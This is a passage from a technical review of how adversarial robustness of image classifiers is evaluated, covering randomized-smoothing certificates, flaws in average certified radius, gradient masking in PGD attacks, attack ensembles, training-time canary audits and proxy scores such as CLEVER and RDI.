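The formula comes from asking which network would be easiest to attack, given only that it returns the answer on a share p of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that it is a network with a flat border at right angles to the attacker's change δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. The change moves the centre of the noise towards this border by ‖δ‖, so the share falls to

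Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. This stays above ½, and the vote stays the same, as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

No larger radius can be certified if p is all that the tester knows. Real networks rarely have the worst possible border, so the vote often withstands larger changes than the certificate covers. The simple formula also assumes that all the remaining votes go to one rival. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) use the same votes to estimate the runner-up's share as well, which can give a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. A certified radius therefore depends on how the votes are analysed as well as on the model.

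The method works on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These figures come from only 500 images, because certifying each one took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the votes, so that certifying a new image takes fewer runs.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all N copies get the same answer, the estimate p is only α^(1/N), where α is the permitted chance of error. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ.

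### Why average certified radius rewards the wrong models

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with zero for wrong answers and abstentions. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) adopted it because certified accuracy varies with the radius, so two models are hard to compare when their curves cross. ACR soon became the main measure of progress. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten customised the network and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone.

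Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier, whose mean minimal distance is infinite, can also have an arbitrarily high ACR. Every image of its chosen class gets the largest radius that N allows, and this limit grows without end as N increases. With K classes, at least one class contains 1/K of the images, so the best constant classifier has an ACR of at least

(1/K) × σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The constant classifier's score grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, it is 0.38σ with the usual 100,000 copies and would be only about 0.6σ with ten billion. Even 0.38σ is troubling, because at σ = 1 a network that Sun and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, on noisy images, gets 0.534. The constant classifier's accuracy doesn't fall as the noise increases, so at σ = 2.25 it would score 0.86, above every CIFAR-10 result in their paper. Papers usually compare models at the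 same σ, which prevents a model from scoring higher just by using more noise but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

The ranking can also depend on the sampling budget. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common labels and σ = 1.

| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
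|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, although neither classifier changes. More copies make the estimate of the 90% share less conservative, which helps the useful classifier at first. But that classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius has no such limit. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.9, against just under 1.3 for the useful classifier, which gets every image right. Certified accuracy at radius 1 ranks the two sensibly, with 100% for the useful classifier and 50% for the constant one.

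This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 for one image adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 for another. Correcting a wrong answer by raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.025σ, so a model would have to correct 28 such images to match the gain from raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one easy image.

A larger radius guarantees robustness to larger changes, so the steepness is not a fault in itself. If all the models use the same settings and one has a higher certified accuracy than the others at every radius, it also has the highest ACR. The problem with ACR is that, as with mean minimal distance, very large values on easy images can outweigh zeros on hard ones.

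### Training on the easy images

To test how far this could go, Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to do well on easy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the network usually got wrong under noise, which were 9% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1. They showed the remaining images with larger estimated radii more often, and they adjusted the noise toward directions more likely to fool the network. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on noisy images.

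| Training | σ | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy images | 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 0% |
| Easy images | 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy images | 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

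The new method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels. It beat the previous best method narrowly at σ = 0.25 (0.564 to 0.562) and σ = 0.5 (0.760 to 0.757), and clearly at σ = 1 (0.844 to 0.815). Discarding hard images alone wasn't enough to set the record at σ = 0.5, where it reached 0.627, while altering the noise alone reached 0.701. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting step achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement that earlier methods had made over ordinary training.

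Whether the new networks are better depends on the range of radii. At σ = 0.5, ordinary training overtakes the easy-image method if the average covers only radii up to 0.5, the standard ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10. The published accuracies at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give an average certified accuracy over this range of about 57% for ordinary training and 55% for the easy-image method. At σ = 0.25, the easy-image method stays ahead, by about 69% to 66%.

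ACR is even less suitable for choosing σ. The network with the highest ACR in the table fails on 58% of unaltered images, counting abstentions as failures. The easy-image network at σ = 0.25 has a much lower ACR, but it certifies 59.3% of images at radius 0.5, while the highest-scoring network certifies 36.5%. The easy-image network is the better choice for anyone who expects attacks of up to 0.5.

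### Publishing the distribution of votes

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using ACR and propose two replacements. One, for when everyone uses the same sampling budget, is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This compares training methods fairly, but the resulting curve doesn't describe any single model, because the accuracy at each radius may come from a different network. A user deploying one network needs that network's own curve.

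If budgets differ, they suggest publishing the distribution of p, measured with many noisy copies of each test image. For each threshold between 0.5 and 1, the distribution gives the share of images whose p is at least that high. One model is better than another if its share is higher at every threshold.

The distribution lets a user work out certified accuracy for a different number of noisy copies without running the model again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image, with α = 0.01 and σ = 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that certifying radius 0.5 then requires a true share of at least 0.81. In the distribution for their own network, 31.6% of images reach that threshold, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies it was 36.5%. A user can also recover the distribution from a published certified-accuracy curve if the original tester used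 enough copies.

For a fixed σ, the distribution therefore holds the same information as the curve. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also points out that certified accuracy at a radius is the share of images with p above the matching cutoff. The proposal avoids ACR's errors mainly because it doesn't average, but it doesn't always identify a single best network. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' own network is the worst of the seven they compare at thresholds below 0.75 and leads only at high thresholds.

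Some researchers have continued to use ACR since Sun and colleagues' paper appeared. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes ACR as a measure of overall robustness, but also reports certified accuracy at separate radii. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy partly so that a classifier that always predicts the most common class can't get a high score. This works when the classes are balanced, but if 90% of network traffic is harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless has 90% certified accuracy at any radius the sampling budget allows. A tester should therefore also report certified accuracy for each class.

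### Accuracy under random perturbation

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to give a worst-case guarantee, but only for the majority vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. Counting a single network's correct answers on noisy inputs gives an average over perturbations, and an attacker may still succeed on every input.

Such an average can violate monotonicity. Suppose an input is a point on a line, and the classifier is wrong only if the point shifts right by 1 to 1.2. The tester draws shifts uniformly between −ε and ε.

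| ε | Length of the range | Length that causes errors | Error rate under random shifts | Robust to an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 8.3% | No |
| 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.2% | No |

Doubling ε from 1.2 to 2.4 halves the error rate.

Trained networks show the same effect. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of ten SVHN classifiers on unaltered images and on images with random changes of up to 8/255. Five were more accurate on the randomly changed images. Four of these gains were under 0.4 points and could be chance, but the accuracy of a network trained with a one-step attack rose from 80.69% to 85.55%. That network's worst-case accuracy at the same perturbation size was at most 32.82%.

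The cancellation of random noise in linear classifiers, mentioned at the start, explains how large the gap can be. Take 3,072 equal weights w, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072wε. If each value instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the change in the score has a standard deviation of only

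wε × √(3,072/3) = 32wε.

To keep its answer under 99% of these random changes, the classifier needs a score of about 2.33 × 32wε = 75wε. An attacker can cancel that score by moving every value by ε/41. So for this classifier, withstanding 99% of random changes at 8/255 is no harder than withstanding an attack of less than 0.2/255.

### The case for tolerating rare errors

Robey and colleagues argue that requiring a classifier to be right under every perturbation is too strict, because a few rare perturbations then determine the result. They propose counting an input as a success if the classifier is right on at least a share 1 − ρ of random perturbations, so ρ = 0.01 allows errors on up to 1% of them. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PRL is their own training method, and the adversarial figures come from a gradient attack.

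| Training | Clean accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Right on at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 80.42% | 48.54% | 78.65% |
| PRL | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

PRL is the best of these methods by the probabilistic measure but the worst against an attacker. TRADES scores slightly worse than ordinary training by the probabilistic measure, yet under attack it still classifies almost half of the images correctly, compared with about one in eighty for ordinary training. A user who expects attacks would therefore make a poor choice by relying on the last column.

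Robey and colleagues also prove that their requirement can be met with almost no loss of accuracy. Their proof covers linear classifiers under ℓ2 perturbations, with two classes of normally distributed inputs, where each input has d values. For any fixed ρ above zero, the lowest possible probabilistic error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the worst case, the gap doesn't disappear as d grows. The cancellation in the linear example suggests that the gap shrinks for ρ above zero because the requirement becomes very easy to meet when inputs have many values, though Robey and colleagues present the result as an advantage over adversarial robustness.

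The measure suits problems in which nobody chooses the perturbation, such as camera sensor noise. A rare pattern that fools the network is unlikely to arise by chance, so a score that this one pattern could reduce to zero would be misleading. Moderate random noise also seldom changes what people see, so label validity is less of a concern than it is for attacks. The test noise still has to resemble the real noise, since sensor noise and compression errors may not be uniform.

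The probabilistic measure can also violate monotonicity. In the example with shifts on a line, the input fails at ρ = 0.05 when ε = 1.2, because 8.3% of the shifts cause an error, but passes when ε = 2.4. Sampling error can also let an image pass when it should fail. Robey and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image, so at ρ = 0.01 an image passes if it has at most one error. An image with a true error rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass about 40% of the time.

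Mu and Lim object that ρ is one more setting to justify, and that a developer can inflate the score by raising it. A statistical test of whether each image meets the limit adds yet another setting, the permitted chance α of a mistaken conclusion. Their alternative, tower robustness, has neither. It is the probability that a model correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input, in other words plain accuracy under random perturbation. They recommend bounding it with the share P of test images that pass a test with tolerance ρ:

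(1 − ρ)(P − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − ρ + ρP/(1 − α).

With P = 90% and both settings at 1%, the bounds are 87% and 99.9%. This range is wide for a quantity that is easy to estimate directly. Drawing one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images would give an unbiased estimate without using ρ, with a margin of about ±0.6 points if the true value is 90%.

Tower robustness is never below robust accuracy, since a model that classifies an image correctly under every allowed change also does so under random ones. Mu and Lim use this to combine proofs with random tests, counting images proven robust as fully correct and sampling around the others. But the gap between the two quantities can be very large. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the training method of Robey and colleagues ranked first, with a lower bound on tower robustness above 90.6%, although its measured robust accuracy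 in the table above is only 0.71%. Adversarial training ranked second, at just over 80%.

### How hard the harmful changes are to find

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, also object that robust accuracy ignores the number of harmful changes, but they still assume an attacker. In their example, a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image would have 0% robust accuracy, the same as no defence. Random draws wouldn't measure the improvement either, because harmful changes are usually too rare to be found that way.

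Their measure, adversarial sparsity, restricts the attacker to part of the allowed set and finds how large that part must be before an attack succeeds. For ℓ∞ changes, it works as follows:

1. Move every pixel value up or down by ε at random.
2. Put the values in a random order, and let the attacker reverse the direction of only the first m.
3. Search for the smallest m at which a gradient attack succeeds.
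4. Repeat with 100 random starting points and average the results.

A higher number means harmful changes are harder to find. The ℓ2 version starts from a random direction and measures the angle the attacker needs to turn away from it. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had an ℓ∞ sparsity of 57 values out of 3,072 and an ℓ2 sparsity of about 10 degrees (0.18 radians). For the same kind of network after adversarial training, the figures were 277 values and 32 degrees.

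Sparsity can distinguish between defences that all have 0% robust accuracy. Compressing images as JPEGs raised an undefended network's ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, which suggests that compression removes some harmful perturbations, but it didn't raise the network's ℓ2 sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that some defences that attacks have broken still offer partial protection under ℓ∞.

Among strong models, however, sparsity often ranks the less robust model higher. The adversarially trained network with a sparsity of 277 had a measured robust accuracy of 47.19%, while a much larger network with 65.83% had a sparsity of only 202. Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only on images that the attack can break. They suggest that better training first protects the images with few harmful changes, which leaves the images that are hardest to protect in the average. For example, if two images have sparsities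 of 300 and 100, the average is 200. Removing every remaining harmful change around the first image takes it out of the calculation, so the average falls to 100.

They mention a possible remedy, giving a fully protected image the highest possible value, 3,072. This would put the two networks in the right order, with scores of roughly 2,090 for the larger and 1,600 for the smaller. But robust accuracy would then determine nearly all of the score. Vulnerable images would contribute only about 70 to the larger network's score and 150 to the smaller's, so the measure would add little to the accuracy it is meant to supplement.

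Sparsity doesn't satisfy monotonicity either. For a network trained at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, sparsity had a local peak at that size, so the network looked less robust to slightly smaller changes than to changes of that size. The measure includes only changes of size exactly ε, and training had apparently removed some harmful changes of size 0.5 but left smaller ones.

Olivier and Raj point out that sparsity can also be high even if half of all changes are harmful. Suppose that a classifier fails whenever one particular pixel value goes up. Half of the random starting points already cause an error, so their sparsity is 0. From the others, the attacker goes through the values in random order until reaching that one, which takes about 1,536 values on average. The classifier fails on half of all full-size changes, yet its overall sparsity is 768, almost three times that of the adversarially trained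 network. Olivier and Raj recommend sparsity as a research tool and think that accuracy, measured or certified, should probably remain the main benchmark for strong defences.

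## Estimating robustness with attacks, certificates and proxies

A tester can choose the right label rule, a safe perturbation size and a sensible summary and still publish a wrong robustness estimate. If an attack finds no harmful change to an image, the test counts the model as robust on that image, even if a better search would have found one.

### How a gradient search fails

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it, and repeats one update many times. For ℓ∞, Salvatore and colleagues write the update as

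next x = Π(x + η · sign(∇L)).

L is the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇L is how fast L rises with each pixel value, η is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a pixel value of 100 whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108.

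PGD can't move if the gradient is zero. The linear classifier from the first section has weights (3, −4) and constant 0.6, and at the input (0.6, 0.25) its r(x) is 0.2 under ℓ∞. If a developer adds a step that rounds both values to the nearest multiple of 0.01, changes of less than 0.005 to this input no longer change the score, so the computed gradient is zero. If PGD starts at the original input, it never moves and finds no error at any ε. Yet lowering the first value by 0.21 and raising the second by 0.21 still changes the answer.

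*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a network having gradients that are no use for finding adversarial examples. It can arise by accident. If the correct label's score leads by 12, the other labels have a probability of a few millionths, which is enough for a gradient. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged but increases the lead to 120. The other labels' probabilities then fall to about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient disappears.

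Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose there are three labels and two changes are available within ε.

| Change | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

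A search for the highest loss can miss a change that fools the network. It picks the change that gives the correct label the lowest probability, p. If that label still ranks first, the tester will record the input as having survived the attack, even if another change with a higher p would have put a wrong label first. This can't happen with only two labels, because the answer is wrong exactly when p is below one half. With more labels, a tester can avoid the problem by running a separate search for each wrong label and maximising its lead over the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network prefers the wrong label. This takes nine searches for ten labels.

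AutoAttack guards against several of these failures by combining four different attacks. In Scionis and colleagues' list, the first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores grow tenfold. Fast Adaptive Boundary searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary. Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradients. A defence can still happen to resist all four, which is why adaptive attacks have lowered some of RobustBench's scores.

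### Defences that only hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. To attack defences that use steps such as rounding, they run the network as designed but calculate the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. In the linear example, this restores the gradient that PGD needs, and the attack succeeds just beyond 0.2.

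Developers began to test their defences with adapted attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although the original papers had tried to test against adapted attacks. Carlini's 2024 paper on a defence called Sabre is subtitled "fixing 1 line of code breaks Sabre". Each of these re-evaluations took expert work on a particular defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* describes such attacks as time-consuming and often not obvious to design, and proposes a general metric for masking instead.

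### Checks on an attack

Some attack failures can be seen in the results without running a new attack. By monotonicity, true robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation size ε. If a tester runs PGD separately at four sizes on the same test examples, and measured accuracy is higher at a larger size than at a smaller one, then PGD missed adversarial examples at the larger size.

| | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 | ε = 8/255 |
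|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured robust accuracy | 70% | 55% | 48% | 52% |
| Valid upper bound | 70% | 55% | 48% | 48% |

The rise from 48% to 52% means that the attack at 8/255 missed harmful changes that the attack at 6/255 had found. Those changes are also allowed at 8/255, so the bound there is at most 48%. Per-image results might lower it further, because the attack at 8/255 may have broken some images that survived at 6/255. More importantly, the attack is unreliable, so the other three figures are probably too high as well.

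This check can't catch a failing minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest harmful change to each image. Scionis and colleagues build their curves by counting the images whose measured distance exceeds ε, so the curves can never rise as ε grows, however inaccurate the distances are.

Testers can also check an attack by running it with a very large ε. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all those identical images the same label, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. At a size of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy is 0% for every classifier that uses at least two labels. If a tester measures 30% at either size, the attack has failed. Changes this large also alter the true label, but that doesn't matter for a test of the attack.

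Running an attack for longer shouldn't make a defence look more robust. If PGD breaks fewer images in 200 steps than in its first 20, the program is probably checking only the last step and missing earlier successes. If accuracy is still falling at 200 steps, the search hasn't finished. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, breaks more images than PGD at the same ε, the gradients are probably misleading or the PGD settings are poor.

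An attack can pass most of these checks and still be useless. On the linear classifier with rounding, PGD gives the same accuracy at every ε and for any number of steps, so it passes the tests for monotonicity and extra effort. Only the test with a very large ε and the gradient-free search show that the attack fails.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a more systematic way to strengthen the search. They collected seven minimum-norm attacks and ran each with up to 1,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network). They repeated the runs from five random starting points where the method allowed it, and aimed other runs at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any run found. They call the resulting accuracy curve the attack frontier.

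Running every attack on every new model would take too much compute, so they built ensembles that need less. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries to whichever attack moves the curve furthest toward the frontier per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13 models, at AutoAttack's usual perturbation sizes.

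| Norm | Models on which the ensemble's accuracy was as low or lower | Average difference from AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower accuracy under attack is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. One ImageNet model had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 3 and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack's figure was at least 4.8 points too high on those 1,000 images. Under ℓ2, the ensemble still did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models when limited to 4,000 queries, so its success doesn't depend on its larger query budget. AutoAttack remains slightly better under ℓ∞, the norm used by the best-known leaderboards. A tester who can run both should count an image as broken if either method breaks it.

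Scionis and colleagues also measure how close each ensemble comes to the frontier. On the 13 test models, the largest ensembles averaged between 98.9% and 99.6% under these three norms. A score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the collection did better. All seven attacks use gradients, so on the linear classifier with rounding they could all fail and the ensemble would still score 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully test defences that hide gradients.

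A related score, the Defense Optimality Index, divides the area under a model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that has, on each image, the largest distance measured for any model in the study. Every model has the same divisor, so the index ranks defences by mean measured distance. It avoids choosing a single ε but, like any such mean, it can hide failures on hard images. A defence that hides its gradients would get inflated distances, which would also raise the divisor and lower every other model's score.

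### Deliberately mislabelled training examples

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, keep the attack fixed and change the training data instead. Their audit works as follows:

1. Train a reference model and find training images that seem easy to push across a border. The program estimates the smallest lead an attacker could leave the correct label as m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is its lead over the runner-up and ‖∇m‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient's entries.
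2. Give these images, the canaries, the runner-up label in place of the correct one.
3. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep the canaries to which it gives the false label.
4. Run 20 steps of PGD towards the original label, and count how many canaries return to it.

The table shows results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with canaries making up 1% of the training set. The last column is the product of the two before it.

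| Training | Robust accuracy | Attack success, ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | Share of all canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses serious weaknesses. The gap between 36.82% and 91.10% is large, but recovering a canary differs from an ordinary robustness failure because the model was wrong about the unaltered image and a small change made it right. When a network memorises one false label in a region that it otherwise labels correctly, a small change should be enough to restore the correct answer. Choosing vulnerable images explains only part of the gap. With randomly chosen images and random false labels, the attack recovered 52.27% of the canaries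 that TRADES had learned, compared with 38.78% success on ordinary images.

The comparison between defences is also doubtful. PGD training looks much weaker than TRADES by the share of learned canaries recovered, 91% against 64%. But PGD training learned far fewer of the false labels, so the two percentages describe different sets of images. As a share of all canaries, recovery is almost equal, at 61.4% for PGD training and 63.0% for TRADES.

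The audit is more convincing as a test of certificates, because one recovered canary inside a certified radius would prove the certificate wrong. Jung and Szyller found none for either randomised smoothing or CROWN-IBP, which calculates ranges for a network's scores. With 1% canaries, the average certified radius under randomised smoothing was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images, so the method correctly gave the vulnerable images much weaker guarantees. Such tests are worth running even though the underlying theorems are sound, because numerical errors in a verifier can let an attacker violate its guarantees, as earlier work cited by Jung and Szyller showed.

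### Reading an attack and a certificate together

An attack and a certificate divide the test images into three groups: those with a known harmful change, those proven robust, and those neither method settles. If an attack breaks 40 images out of 100 and a proof covers another 45, true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. The 15-point gap is the share of unsettled images.

Because of monotonicity, a tester can reuse results from other perturbation sizes. A proof of robustness at 8/255 also holds at 4/255, and a harmful change found at 4/255 also counts at 8/255.

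For two models A and B, the true difference RA_A − RA_B lies between

certified_A − measured_B and measured_A − certified_B.

The table applies this to a model A whose interval is 45% to 60%.

| Model B's interval | A's lead over B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 42% | 3 to 30 points | A is more robust |
| 50% to 55% | −10 to 10 points | Unknown |
| 0% to 58% | −13 to 60 points | Unknown |

The two CIFAR-10 networks of Melis and colleagues, described earlier, are a real example of overlap. The one trained only against attacks could be up to 6.15 points more robust than the other or up to 36.69 points less robust. Comparing the models image by image reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow this range, because a network could still be either robust or vulnerable on each unsettled image.

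The lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from an attack must describe the same classifier, images, norm and ε. A smoothing certificate, for example, applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, so attacking the underlying network alone doesn't give an upper bound for the vote. If the setups match and certified accuracy is still higher than accuracy under attack, at least one of the two programs contains an error, such as an attack that changes an image by more than ε or a proof that ignores rounding.

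Most of the strongest networks have no useful certificate, so the proven lower bound on their robust accuracy is zero and nobody can prove that one is more robust than another. But if several very different attacks, including adaptive ones, leave one model with 70% accuracy and another with 50%, the first is probably more robust. A lead of one or two points is much weaker evidence, since one new attack could remove it.

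### CLEVER and the hidden gradient

Because attacks are slow and depend on the tester's skill, researchers have looked for proxies, which estimate robustness from the model itself. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced one of the best known, CLEVER. It starts from a real guarantee. Let g be the lead of the network's answer over another label, and let L be the steepest slope of g anywhere within distance R of the image. A change of size d can reduce the lead by at most L × d, so the other label can't win at any distance below

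min(g ÷ L, R).

For the linear classifier without rounding, g is 1.4 and the ℓ∞ slope is 7 everywhere, so the result is 1.4/7 = 0.2, which is exactly r(x).

Nobody knows the steepest slope in a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws 1,024 random points around the image, calculates the slope at each and keeps the largest, then repeats this 500 times. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, describes which kinds of curve such maxima can follow. CLEVER fits a curve with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and uses that end as L. If the samples miss the steepest places, L is too small, so the score is too large and the guarantee no longer holds.

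The original CLEVER paper already reports cases where the supposed lower bound was larger than the distance at which an attack had succeeded. Under ℓ2, this happened on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, depending on the target label, and on at most 4% for two other ImageNet networks. The worst average result was for a small CIFAR-10 network, with attacks aimed at the most likely wrong label. CLEVER's average score was 0.599, but the attack needed an average change of only 0.262. Weng and colleagues correctly emphasise that the scores stayed below the attack distances in most cases, but a lower bound has to hold in every case.

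Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER's error can be as large as the method allows. He put a rounding step in front of an ordinary fragile network. Almost every sampled slope is then zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score, R. Goodfellow argues that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score should not be treated as one.

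CLEVER's guarantee doesn't cover functions with sudden jumps, so a defender of the method could object that it doesn't apply to the rounding step. Goodfellow answers by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. A developer can make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as desired by making the ramps narrow enough. The argument still works with thousands of pixel values, but the ramps have to be extremely narrow because any one value could land on a ramp.

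The CLEVER team replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They calculate slopes as if the rounding step did nothing, the same remedy that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used in attacks. They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, skipping those that the network got wrong. For the runner-up label, the average score was 0.142 without an added step, 0.102 when the network first reduced the number of colours and 0.115 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG. The added steps no longer raised the score, so the remedy worked in these cases.

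Their conclusion that Goodfellow's concerns can be "safely eliminated" goes too far. The tester has to know which part of the network masks the gradient, and someone who knows that can usually build an adaptive attack too. Goodfellow's objection about silent failures also stands, because CLEVER gives no warning when its assumptions fail. The errors on Inception-v3 occurred even without deliberate masking.

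### Scores from features and dimensions

Other proxies use the way a network groups its inputs. *ROBY* (2020) is built on the idea that a robust network keeps images of the same class close together in its internal features and different classes far apart. A later measure, RDI, uses the same idea with a different formula. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, define it as

RDI = (between − within) ÷ (the larger of the two).

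Here "within" is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and "between" is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If "between" is 3 and "within" is 1, RDI is 0.67, where the best possible score is 1. Calculating RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for PGD.

Song and colleagues criticise ROBY for rescaling its distances separately within each model, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. In their MNIST test, ROBY gave its worst score to the network that was second most robust of six under attack. On each of five image collections, RDI ranked the six or seven networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under four attacks. A random ordering of six networks would match only one time in 720, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

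The attack results that RDI correlates with are less trustworthy. On CIFAR-10, the nominal ε was 0.1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move at most 0.025 from its starting point. The six networks appear to have had no defence, yet they kept between 9% and 27% accuracy under PGD. By contrast, the undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had 0% at 8/255, or about 0.03. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and ran for 200 iterations, lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all six networks. RDI may therefore predict how well ordinary networks withstand a weak attack, rather than their robust accuracy.

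RDI can also change when none of the model's answers do. Song and colleagues compute it from features that have one number per label. Suppose a developer replaces these numbers with a 1 for the predicted label and a 0 for every other label. The model still gives the same answer for every image, including altered ones, so its robust accuracy doesn't change. But all images with the same predicted label now have identical features, so the variation within each predicted label is zero and RDI is 1.

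Salvatore and colleagues (2026) link robustness to a different property. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence is high enough. They then estimate the set's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the samples vary, as

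(sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances),

with one variance for each principal direction. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 100.

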